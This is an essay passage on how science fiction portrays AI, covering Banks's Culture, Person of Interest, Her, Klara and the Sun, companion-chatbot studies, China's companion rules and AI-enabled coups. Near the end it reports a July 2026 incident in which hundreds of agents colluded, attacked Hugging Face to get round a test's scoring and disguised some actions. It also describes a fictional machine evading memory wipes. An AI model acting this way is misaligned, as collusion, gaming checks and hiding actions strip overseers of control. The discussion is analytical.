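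The Minds have little reason to exploit anyone, since simple machines do all the dull work and there is plenty of everything. Anyone can call a vote, and each human or machine affected has one vote. The Culture also treats dissenters better than most real states do. People who dislike it can leave. When it voted to go to war with the Idirans, the ships and habitats that disagreed declared themselves neutral, and many of their people never fully rejoined it.

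Banks also answers the fear that a powerful AI would take over the whole galaxy. He thinks it would find a universe full of copies of itself boring. This is a fair objection to the idea that every goal leads to endless expansion, but it relies on the AI enjoying variety. The Culture's AIs do so because other AIs designed them to find existence interesting. Banks doesn't explain how the first generation turned out well, which is the step that matters most to anyone hoping to build a Culture. He says only that the Culture's formation was much more troubled than its later history suggests.

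*Excession* (1996) puts the Minds' honesty in doubt. While the Culture investigates a mysterious object in space, a group of Minds uses the crisis to start a war with the Affront, a species that delights in cruelty. A ship in the conspiracy helps the Affront capture a store of old Culture warships, so that the Culture will have to fight the Affront and can then reform them. The conspirators deceive other Minds as well as humans, and other Minds uncover the plot.

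People can't meaningfully consent to a government unless they can refuse and know roughly what they are agreeing to. Culture citizens can refuse, by voting or leaving. But in a vote on this war, they would be judging a crisis that some Minds had secretly arranged, and their information would reach them through systems run by Minds. The conspirators may be right that defeating the Affront would prevent more suffering than it caused. That would justify the result, if anything could, but the vote still would not amount to consent.

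In an interview with Strange Horizons, Banks said that the Culture had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing the right thing when it interfered in other societies. The proof was statistical, so outsiders could accept it only if they trusted the figures, which the Minds are best able to produce.

The Culture's best safeguard is that there are many Minds. If ten Minds each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a plot, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 97%. But if all ten had the same blind spot, the chance would still be only 30%, and if all ten were conspirators it would be zero. AIs have designed the Culture's AIs for most of its history, so the Minds could well share a blind spot. According to *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay posted on an online forum, the Minds don't inspect one another for bad intentions, and destroy a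 rogue only after it has acted. The Culture also strongly disapproves of reading minds without permission, which protects conspirators' privacy along with everyone else's, and other Minds shun the one ship in *Excession* that does it.

Still, other rulers may be worse than the Minds. The Affront, who govern themselves, are monstrous. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Culture a liberal utopia with "dark places". A citizen could know about these and reasonably choose to stay, though nobody in the Culture could know that they had found them all.

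### People who rule through machines

Machines also give power to the people who control them. In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the programmer Harold Finch builds a surveillance system called the Machine for the American government. It monitors everyone through cameras, phones and computers, but gives officials only the identity number of someone connected with a planned attack. They can't find out why it picked that person or use it to look up anyone else. Finch designed it this way because he feared that officials would otherwise use it against their political opponents.

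Finch's design prevents officials from asking the Machine questions, which stops them from using it to look up a rival but makes it less accountable, because they can't check whether it is wrong. Finch also fails to keep the Machine under his own control. He makes it delete its memories every day so that it won't develop too far, but it sets up a company whose staff print them out and type them back in. Its reason for resisting is the one instrumental convergence would predict.

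Samaritan, a rival system, has fewer restrictions. A private company secures access to the government's surveillance data for it, and officials agree because Samaritan will answer their questions. The head of the company, John Greer, then asks Samaritan for orders. People who set out to rule through a machine may end up working for it, though perhaps less willingly than Greer.

In *What science fiction tells us about our trouble with AI*, the literature lecturer Slocombe sees hypocrisy in stories that make surveillance by an AI seem worse than surveillance by governments and corporations. *Person of Interest* largely avoids this hypocrisy, since the officials who run its surveillance programme also kill people to keep it secret.

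Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this fear formally in *AI-enabled coups*. They consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at planning, designing weapons and attacking computers. The people best placed to misuse these systems are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson begins by explaining that without AI, coup plotters need other people to cooperate. In August 1991, for instance, members of the Soviet security forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

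Replacing people with obedient machines removes opportunities to refuse. Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 people, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI replaces 17 of them, the chance rises to about 73%. These figures are only illustrative, because real plots can survive some refusals and one person's refusal often encourages others.

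*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself. In the second case, the systems would resemble Ash, the robot in *Alien* that secretly serves the company against the crew, so methods for finding hidden aims would matter a great deal.

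Čapek's *R.U.R.* anticipated the danger of people ruling through machines. Before Helena learns of the revolt, she reads newspaper reports of earlier robot violence. Robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 civilians in occupied territory, evidently on their commander's orders, and robot infantry have fired on a crowd in Madrid during a rebellion against the government. These robots are doing what their owners want. The play doesn't show what the owners gain, because the revolt soon kills them too.

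A reader who replied to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a human coup would also make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Greer is in this position with Samaritan, although he welcomes it.

Preventing coups conflicts with making machines accept correction. A machine that obeys whoever controls it is easy to correct but ideal for a dictator. One that refuses to help with a coup must judge which orders are legitimate, and if its judgement is bad, it may refuse a legitimate order to shut down. Developers could reduce the conflict by letting a machine refuse to act but never letting it resist being switched off. Such a machine would refuse to fire on the crowd in Madrid, but its owner could still replace it with one that obeyed.

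## Living alongside machines

Scrapping a robot soldier because it won't fire on a crowd is bad for the crowd, and some writers have also wondered whether it wrongs the robot. The difficulty in their stories lies in what people and machines owe each other, what each has to disclose, and who is free to leave, rather than in anyone trying to take over the world.

### A lover with thousands of other conversations

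In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man whose marriage is ending, installs an operating system that can talk. It calls itself Samantha, and the two fall in love. Near the end he thinks to ask whether she talks to anyone else. She is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641. Soon afterwards, Samantha and all the other operating systems leave for good.

Theodore has always known that Samantha is software, but he wrongly assumes, from his experience of relationships with people, that he is her only partner. She answers truthfully once he asks, but she admits that she had been trying to work out how to tell him before then, so she knew he would mind. If she kept quiet to avoid losing him, she deceived him by concealing the truth.

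People are often jealous because they lose a partner's time to someone else, but Theodore loses none of Samantha's. A person who divided a sixteen-hour day equally among 8,316 people could give each about seven seconds, while Samantha can give every one her full attention. Still, Theodore wanted to be the one she had chosen, and he might never have let himself fall in love if he had known about the others. In deciding what an AI should disclose, it seems better to consider what a user would want to know before becoming attached than whether the secret deprives them of anything.

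Like Samantha in *Her*, real chatbots hold thousands of conversations at once, but they can't leave their users as she does. The company behind a chatbot can withdraw it, change its personality or raise its price, none of which the company that sold Samantha does in the film.

### Twenty years of upbringing

Ted Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) is largely about that kind of commercial decision. The company Blue Gamma sells digients, digital creatures that live in a virtual world and learn like children. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains them. Customers lose interest, the company closes, and a few owners, including Ana, keep raising their digients for years. Then a newer virtual world replaces the one they live in, and their software won't run on it.

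The owners can't afford the conversion. One company offers to pay in return for copies of the digients that it can turn into sexual partners. Another, which makes intelligent products, isn't interested. Ana realises that it wants something that responds like a person but doesn't have to be treated like one.

Parents' duties usually shrink as a child learns to earn a living. A digient can't own anything or pay for the computers it runs on, so Ana's duties have no natural end. She could escape them without doing anything cruel, because an owner can suspend a digient painlessly and never restart it, as many customers do.

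Chiang assumes that a mind needs twenty years to acquire common sense because nothing can substitute for experience. Language models are some evidence against this, since they learn a great deal from text without a childhood. Even in the story, only the first copy of a digient needs to be raised, which is why a company would pay for one that was raised well. Upkeep would be a problem even if Chiang's assumption were wrong, because any program that people care about needs somebody to keep it running.

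### The robot in the scrapyard

Klara, who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is a solar-powered Artificial Friend. A mother buys Klara as company for her seriously ill daughter, Josie. Klara believes that the Sun can cure Josie, and gives up some of the fluid in her head to sabotage a machine whose smoke blocks the sunlight. Josie recovers, grows up and leaves for college. Her mother refuses to let a scientist take Klara apart for research, but Klara ends up in a scrapyard, putting her memories in order.

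Someone's contentment is poor evidence that they are treated fairly if somebody else produced it in them. Klara, in *Klara and the Sun*, doesn't complain, but her makers designed her to be devoted and could presumably have made her content with much worse treatment. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" make their inventor content by operating on his brain.

A defender of the family could reply that every preference has a cause. Breeders gave sheepdogs their love of herding, and few people think a sheepdog's pleasure in it is worthless. That is a good reason to let Klara look after Josie, but it doesn't justify dumping Klara afterwards, any more than it would justify abandoning an old sheepdog.

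### Freedom under the Second Law

In Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a household robot named Andrew earns money by carving wood and asks a court for his freedom. The judge grants it, ruling that nobody may deny freedom to an object whose mind is advanced enough to understand and want it. Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), would fail this test because she never asks for freedom, and a manufacturer could avoid such a ruling by building machines that don't want to be free.

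Andrew also gains less from freedom than he hoped, because the Second Law still makes him obey human beings. When two young men decide to make him take himself apart, he can't refuse, and he is saved only because a member of his former owner's family arrives. The family then campaigns for a law to protect robots. Andrew eventually replaces his body with one like a human's, but the legislature accepts him as a man only after he has arranged for his brain to fail, and he dies at the age of two hundred.

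Asimov separates several things that "robot rights" can mean: keeping one's earnings, having no owner, protection from abuse, and recognition as human. A machine might need one without the others. Andrew can suffer abuse whether or not he is mortal, for example, and companies own property without being considered human. One of Chiang's digients hopes to become a corporation for this reason. Sidra, in *A Closed and Common Orbit*, has no legal standing, so she has to pass for human.

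### Wanting both a mind and a servant

Ana's would-be customers illustrate an argument in *AI slaves* (Singler, 2018), an anthropologist's essay on how people talk about AI. Developers say they are working towards ever smarter machines, while the public hopes for better slaves. An American advertisement of the 1950s promised robot "slaves" for everyone by 1965. But people think servitude is incompatible with having a mind, so they expect a machine with a mind to want its freedom, and they keep telling stories in which it rebels.

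The argument explains *R.U.R.* well, but it depends on minds wanting to be free. Klara has a mind and wants to serve. Making every machine like her might prevent a revolt, but it wouldn't settle whether people should make such minds. *Her* doesn't fit the argument either, since Samantha outgrows Theodore rather than rebelling against him.

Singler's account might also be mainly about the West. The Royal Society contrasts the killer robot from *The Terminator*, the machine that most often illustrates AI in Britain, with Japan's Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. It describes the machines of Japanese fiction as more often friends or tools than slaves, also citing Astro Boy, the friendly hero of a long-running comic, and Tetsujin-28, a giant robot that people steer by remote control.

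The contrast has many exceptions:

- **Western companions.** R2-D2, WALL-E, TARS and Klara are all friendly, as are most of the Minds in Banks's Culture novels.
- **Japanese rebels.** Osamu Tezuka, who created Astro Boy, had already drawn a robot revolt in *Metropolis* (1949).
- **Japanese machines that people mistreat.** Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, and sells him to a circus when he fails to grow. In the film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a program that began as a government spying tool asks for political asylum.

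Friendliness doesn't rule out servitude either. Singler mentions Azuma Hikari, a Japanese AI assistant that claims to miss its "master" when he is away.

The comparison is also uneven because Doraemon comes from a children's comic and the Terminator from a violent film for adults. The Royal Society's project had studied only English-language Western narratives at that point, and its report presents the Japanese examples as a reason for further research. The Royal Society's announcement, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), states less carefully that Western narratives "predominantly" show hyper-aggressive figures. The examples show that both kinds of story exist in both places, but they don't show how common each kind is.

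### What companion chatbots do to people

Millions of people now talk to chatbots for company, so researchers can measure some of what Jonze imagined. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the strongest study so far, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted this direction to make five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

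In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. The warmth had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being. About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, and the researchers estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one adds one such person for every 23 users.

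At the end of the month, 44% of participants gave up extra time to say goodbye. Some of this was probably politeness, since people said goodbye to cold versions about as often as to warm ones. But participants were twice as likely to say goodbye as people in a separate group who had only one conversation.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who, unlike these participants, had gone looking for a companion. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The effect on well-being through less time with people was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations lower for someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average. The researchers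 also can't tell which came first, because they measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey. People who see less of their friends may turn to chatbots.

AI companions seem to help in the short term. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, talking to one relieves loneliness more than watching YouTube does, and about as much as talking to a stranger. But in one study, texting a randomly chosen person every day worked better than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

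The distress is clearest when a company changes the product. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model whose flattery it had tried to correct that spring, with GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over losing something "like a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who felt they had lost a companion. In a Reddit community that *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed, some members wore wedding rings for their chatbots and mourned when an update changed them. These are the most attached users, so their reactions don't show how common such grief is. But *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) points out that the company decides alone and needs nobody's consent, which is true for every user, as it is for Chiang's digient owners.

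### China's rules on human-like services

Since 15 July 2026, China has regulated AI services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of talking. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt. Providers may not make replacing people's social lives a goal of the service, or flatter users so much that they become dependent. The table follows the full text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation.

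| What a provider must do | What it would change in the stories |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use | Little for Theodore, who knows that Samantha is software but not that she has other lovers |
| Let users leave easily, without prolonging the conversation to keep them | Nothing, because Theodore can always leave and it is Samantha who goes |
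| Give notice before ending a service or, if that is impossible, announce the closure promptly | Digient owners would have a warning, but no way to keep their digients running |
| Let users copy and delete their chat records | Theodore could keep his conversations, but not Samantha |
| Refuse to provide minors with virtual partners or relatives | Josie might still have Klara, if a friend doesn't count as either |

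Providers owe all these duties to users and none to the AI. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) even when someone is harmed, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

The rules still allow adults to have virtual partners, but several large companies withdrew their companions. ByteDance closed the feature that let users create their own characters on Doubao, its chatbot, which has more than 300 million monthly users according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. IBTimes UK's *'He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover'* reports that users had made more than eight million of these characters. Users had until mid-October to export their conversations, but couldn't move a character's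 personality to another service. A law meant to protect people from unhealthy attachment led to many sudden separations. That may still be better than letting the attachments deepen, but a required transition period would have made the separations less abrupt.

### Preparation or false lesson?

Some people think that stories like Klara's prepare readers for machines with moral standing, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Others think such stories teach people to see minds where there are none. The novelist L. R. Lam takes the second view in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, arguing that the many conscious machines in fiction lead people to think language models "are more than they are". In the same article, Singler accepts that science fiction has an influence but says it isn't to blame. Machines in stories have to talk to the other characters, which reinforces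 people's habit of treating fluent speech as a sign of intelligence, and companies model some chatbots on these machines.

Both mistakes have costs, and a simple calculation shows how they compare. Let *p* be the probability that a machine has interests that matter, *N* the harm of neglecting them if it does, and *C* the cost of caring for it needlessly if it doesn't. Caring is the better choice when

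*pN* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*N* + *C*)

If neglecting a machine that feels would be nine times as bad as caring for one that doesn't, a 10% chance that it feels is enough to justify care. The chance has to be above 90% if needless care would be nine times as bad as neglect, perhaps because people give up human company for a machine that feels nothing.

Klara narrates Ishiguro's novel, so readers know from the first page that she has thoughts and feelings, and they never have to estimate *p*. Her story can teach them a good deal about *N*, including how decent people come to leave a loyal companion in a scrapyard, but it can't help them decide whether a particular chatbot has thoughts and feelings as Klara does or only talks like her.

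In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to a warm chatbot for a month rated AI 11 points higher on a 100-point scale for seeming conscious than people who had talked to a cold one, and about 5 points higher for actually being conscious. The researchers used the same underlying model for both and changed only how relationship-seeking it was. This supports Singler's defence of fiction, since a chatbot's manner can shift such beliefs without anyone reading a novel. It doesn't refute Lam, because the participants had grown up with films about talking machines, and the trial didn't compare them with people who hadn't.

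## How the needs of a plot distort the picture

Klara, the robot who narrates *Klara and the Sun*, has thoughts and feelings partly because a robot with no inner life couldn't have told the story. Ishiguro may also have wanted to say something about machine minds. Writers give fictional machines many of their features to make a story work, and readers who take those features for informed guesses about the technology can pick up errors that nobody meant to teach.

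### What a plot needs

Audiences can follow one villain more easily than many small causes, so writers tend to concentrate the danger in a single character. HAL is one computer on one ship, and although *R.U.R.* has millions of robots, Čapek still makes Radius their leader. Someone used to such plots will look for the one bad machine and may overlook gradual disempowerment, which has no villain.

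A villain needs a motive that the audience can grasp quickly, such as fear, ambition or revenge. People used to such motives may see schemes in an AI's ordinary mistakes. They may also relax too soon when they find no malice. The flattering version of GPT-4o had no malice, yet it encouraged impulsive actions.

Films also need something to show on screen. In *Ex Machina*, Ava has a face, so Caleb can fall for her and the audience can watch it happen. A language model has no single body that people could fight or lock up, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once.

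Giving a machine a human body also means choosing its apparent sex, age and race. In "The Whiteness of AI" (2020), Cave and Dihal argue that people mostly picture intelligent machines as white, in colour, ethnicity or both. They attribute this partly to who makes the pictures and partly to a habit of associating intelligence and power with white people. *Ex Machina* fits the pattern well. Ava, who outwits everyone, looks white, while Kyoko, the robot who helps her kill Nathan, looks Japanese, never speaks and serves the meals. There could be many reasons for the casting in a single film, so the argument depends on the pattern across many works.

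Suspense usually requires a struggle that people could win. In the *Terminator* films, a computer network can destroy civilisation and send killers back in time, but it usually sends them one at a time, which gives the heroes a chance. Viewers may come to expect a dangerous machine to give some warning and leave people a way to defeat it. This is only a tendency, since the machines win in *R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and "With Folded Hands".

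Finally, plots are built around decisive moments. Walton observes in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) that recent AI stories often have a marked "before" and "after", separated by a technological breakthrough. People who expect such a moment may wait for it while the change happens gradually. For example, OpenAI's flattering model arrived in a routine update.

### Minds cleverer than the writer

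Early in his career, the American writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. According to a post by the Lifeboat Foundation, John W. Campbell, the leading science fiction editor of the time, rejected it with the reply, "Sorry — you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." To show how a much cleverer mind would solve a problem, a writer has to think of the solution, which requires being just as clever.

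In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this to the whole genre. He expected people to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that intelligence to create still greater intelligence at increasing speed. He wrote that writers who seriously tried to work out where technology was going felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even a story about an empire within the solar system seemed to lie beyond the wall.

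Writers can partly get round the problem, because they can spend a week on a reply that a character gives in a second, and they know how the plot will end. But this mostly produces what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster. He contrasts it with strong superhumanity, which would differ from us in kind, and asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak version. Colossus is an example, since it never tires and misses very little, but bargains and threatens much as a human dictator would.

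Vinge told Strange Horizons about two ways of avoiding the problem in his fiction. One is to include a disaster large enough to set technology back to a level he can describe. The other, which he used in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, is to divide space into Zones that limit how far progress can go. Both solutions keep the cleverest minds mostly out of sight. In *Golem XIV*, Lem let the superior mind speak but had it simplify everything for its listeners.

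Showing how a superior mind would succeed is harder than arguing that it would. A weak chess player can't work out a grandmaster's moves in advance but can safely predict who will win. Similarly, an analyst can argue that a far more capable system would get its way without being able to say how. Most readers find such an argument less convincing than a plot with a definite plan, but a human thought up that plan, so other humans can think of ways to stop it.

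### Fictional evidence and good stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, complains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that when he raises the subject of advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He calls the mistake of treating invented events as real examples "generalizing from fictional evidence".

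People who make this mistake know the films are fiction, but when told to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, just as they might ask about a real war on another planet. Yudkowsky once did something similar. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a fictional character.

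Tunç may still reflect Vinge's considered opinion about the future, and a well-informed author's opinion deserves some weight. But Vinge may have made Tunç weak simply because the plot needed him to be.

A story also hides its author's uncertainty. An analyst can say "I don't know" or give several possibilities with a probability for each, but a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

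His strongest argument is that most of the evidence needed to predict the future goes into finding the few possibilities worth discussing. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely futures, and each piece of evidence rules out half of those remaining. It takes eight pieces to reduce the list to four, and only two more to reduce it to one. Someone who begins by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has let a film-maker choose the possibility instead of using evidence to find it. The question also frames the subject as a war between two sides, so even people who answer no have started by thinking about who would win.

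This is a little hard on fiction, because an imagined failure like the one in "Runaround" can suggest what to investigate. Yudkowsky would probably reply that people who borrow a novelist's imagination stop using their own, which he considers the most damaging effect. His essay gives anecdotes, but they don't show how often this happens.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom describes a related problem that he calls good-story bias. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the chance of futures that make good stories. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and without another civilisation taking its place. He thinks this may be much more likely than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but people may dismiss it as far-fetched because it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

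Bostrom suggests giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones, which might raise the estimated overall risk of extinction. But his argument starts from a supposition about where people's intuitions come from, and he describes the evidence on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous. He also doesn't say how large the correction should be, and many boring possibilities are very unlikely too.

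### Long stories and many routes

Detail makes a story more vivid, but it also makes the whole story less likely to come true. The film *Colossus* needs roughly eight things to happen. America hands its nuclear weapons to a computer and seals it off, the Soviet Union builds a similar machine, the two machines make contact, the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles in reply, an attempt at sabotage fails, and Colossus decides to rule the world. Suppose each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, which is generous. The chance of the whole story is then

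0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or about 17%

Each event in the film seems to explain the next, so the story doesn't feel five times less likely at the end than it did after the first step.

Multiplying in this way can also make a prediction look less likely than it is. If the first step has an 80% chance but makes each of the others 95% likely, the whole story has a chance of about 56%. Some steps may also be unnecessary. Colossus could perhaps have taken over without a Soviet partner, so an estimate of the chance of a takeover should leave that step out.

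People who find *Colossus* unbelievable may go on to reject the general claim that humans could lose control of their machines. But a general claim can come true in many ways. Suppose there are ten independent routes to losing control, each with only a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%

If somebody then proves one route impossible, the other nine still give about 37%. Completely refuting the scenario in *The Terminator* would therefore change the overall estimate very little.

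The 40% figure assumes that the routes are independent, and real ones probably aren't. Suppose all ten require AI to become far more capable than it is now, which has a 50% chance, and each then has a 10% chance of happening. Every route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one happening falls to about 33%. If the ten routes always happened together or not at all, it would be only 5%. Somebody who doubts the general claim would therefore do better to argue against a condition that many routes share than against the least plausible film.

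### Objections from critics of science fiction

In *Beware of fictional AI narratives*, Hermann (2020) warns against treating fictional AI as a description of the real technology. Walton goes further and suggests that science fiction may be an especially bad setting for thinking about machine learning, the statistical method behind most current AI.

Walton looks mainly at short fiction from the decade before 2024. Machine learning had transformed AI by then, but most of the stories were still about whether a machine could feel, fall in love or rebel. Many of the harms Walton worries about have no close human equivalent. They include biased automated decisions, surveillance, the environmental damage from running AI, and the loss of skills when organisations hand work over to it. A story about an uprising does little to help readers notice these harms, or see that they fall most heavily on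 people who are already badly off.

Fiction can also make a real technical problem harder to understand. In *Klara and the Sun*, a scientist wants to take Klara apart to find out what goes on inside a machine's mind. Researchers want to know the same about real models. But, as Walton points out, Klara can explain herself and often does. The human characters can't see into her mind, just as they can't see into each other's.

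In Jeff Hewitt's story "The Big Four v. ORWELL" (2023), the AI keeps an exact copy of everything it has read. Real language models generally don't, and developers treat word-for-word recall of the training text as a fault. Many people already believe that real models keep such copies, so the story can reinforce that mistake.

Even a writer who knows about such traps finds them hard to avoid. Peter Watts's "Malak" (2010) follows a military drone that turns against its commanders, and Watts repeatedly tells the reader that it feels nothing and isn't aware of itself. But he also has to describe what it does, and Walton notes that he uses words like "hesitated" and "uncertain". Adding a disclaimer to every such word would have made the story unreadable.

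Walton does find exceptions, such as Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020), which deals with persistent bias, secrecy about data, and whether some tasks should go to an AI at all. Walton thinks stories like this succeed mostly in spite of their genre. That would be hard to disprove, because a critic can credit every success to the writer and blame every failure on science fiction. Walton also chose the stories without counting how common each type is, and accepted that writers might soon change their habits now that they were using ChatGPT.

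Defenders can reply that many of these stories aren't really about machines. *R.U.R.* is largely about industrial labour. Annalee Newitz's "The Blue Fairy's Manifesto" (2020), in which a drone tries to recruit factory robots to a rebellion, is about organising workers. Whether Newitz portrays robots accurately matters as little as whether George Orwell portrays pigs accurately in *Animal Farm*.

This is a good defence of the stories as literature, but it makes them worse evidence about AI. If the robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* rebel because they stand for workers, we may learn something about workers from the play, but it gives us no reason to expect machines to rebel.

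Walton answers that science fiction may be a poor guide to capitalism and racism too, because an invented world can make a weak political idea look more convincing than it should. In Walton's view, the Newitz story does this by mocking a left-wing agitator. This criticism seems partly to reflect disagreement with Newitz's politics, and a reader who shared them might find the story perceptive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

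The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides a real event to compare with familiar plots. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these took part in the attack. A mistake in the test had given many agents impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended method too. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built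 such a check. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scoring worked, so that they could get round it.

thezvi (2026) writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the agents had mostly stopped by the time anyone shut them out.

| What a familiar plot would suggest | What happened |
|---|---|
| One machine is behind it | About 700 agents took part. The main coordinator gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments during the periods when it was active |
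| It wants freedom, power or revenge | The agents mainly wanted to know how a test was scored |
| It has a body, or at least a voice | Agents running on several different models sent one another text |
| It turns on its makers at a decisive moment | Over about three days, the agents moved from asking for help to sharing ways to cheat, and then to the attack |
| People discover it, fight back and win | Most of the activity had ended before people shut the agents out |

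The motive surprised even Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. She has written that she began the investigation thinking the agents were trying to steal the answers, which would have made a simpler story.

Some of the reporting also dramatises what AI agents do. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes agents "sacrificing" themselves for the good of the "swarm", and quotes a METR employee who called them a "mini-society". The agents used some of these words themselves, but an agent usually risked only failing its own task, and "sacrifice" makes that sound like death. The behaviour is still worrying, because developers use scores to shape what agents do, and this may work less well on agents that will give up their own score to help others.

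Some plots came fairly close. Colossus and Guardian insist on communicating against their governments' wishes, and in "Little Lost Robot" one robot talks the others into spoiling Calvin's test. The real agents also disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. These similarities weaken Walton's case a little, since a reader of robot stories might have been quicker to suspect secret cooperation than someone who thought of AI only as applied statistics.

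thezvi thinks that the events match what people worried about AI had long predicted. They may well do, but people have written so many predictions and stories about AI that some were bound to fit. A fairer test would take a list of predictions made before July 2026 and count the failures as well.

The investigators' account of the motive is also uncertain. They inferred it largely from what the agents wrote, which was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but Mother Jones reports that they weren't confident they would have.

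A motive is also less useful to an engineer than to a novelist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour. This investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so the report describes in fair detail what the agents were trying to do, but can't show which part of their training made them willing to do it.

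### Dismissing a claim because it sounds like science fiction

If somebody had published the events of July 2026 as a story, thezvi writes, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose" and found its humans too blind and stupid to be believable. H. G. Wells similarly predicted in his essay "The Extinction of Man" that if a writer put a sober probability of this kind into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it impossible.

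Those readers and reviewers make the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky describes. A film about an event isn't evidence for or against the event happening. Novelists have imagined so many futures that almost any large change will resemble one of their books. Suppose a claim about future technology has a 10% chance of being true, and that 90% of false claims of this kind and 80% of true ones sound like science fiction. Learning that this claim sounds like science fiction should lower the chance that it's true only to about 9%.

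The resemblance matters more when it explains why somebody believes the claim. If a friend fears a robot uprising only because of *The Terminator*, that fear is no evidence about robots. But other people may have better reasons for a similar fear, and the film doesn't weaken those reasons.

Restating the claim without the story often makes it easier to test. Few people could say how to test whether machines will rise up against us, but researchers could give some agents tasks they can complete and others tasks they can't, and see whether the second group is more likely to break rules.

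## What stories do to public opinion and policy

Yudkowsky's complaint that people reason from *The Terminator* is based on his own conversations. Psychologists have tested the broader claim that stories change people's beliefs about the real world. They gave participants something to read or watch and questioned them afterwards.

### Getting lost in a story

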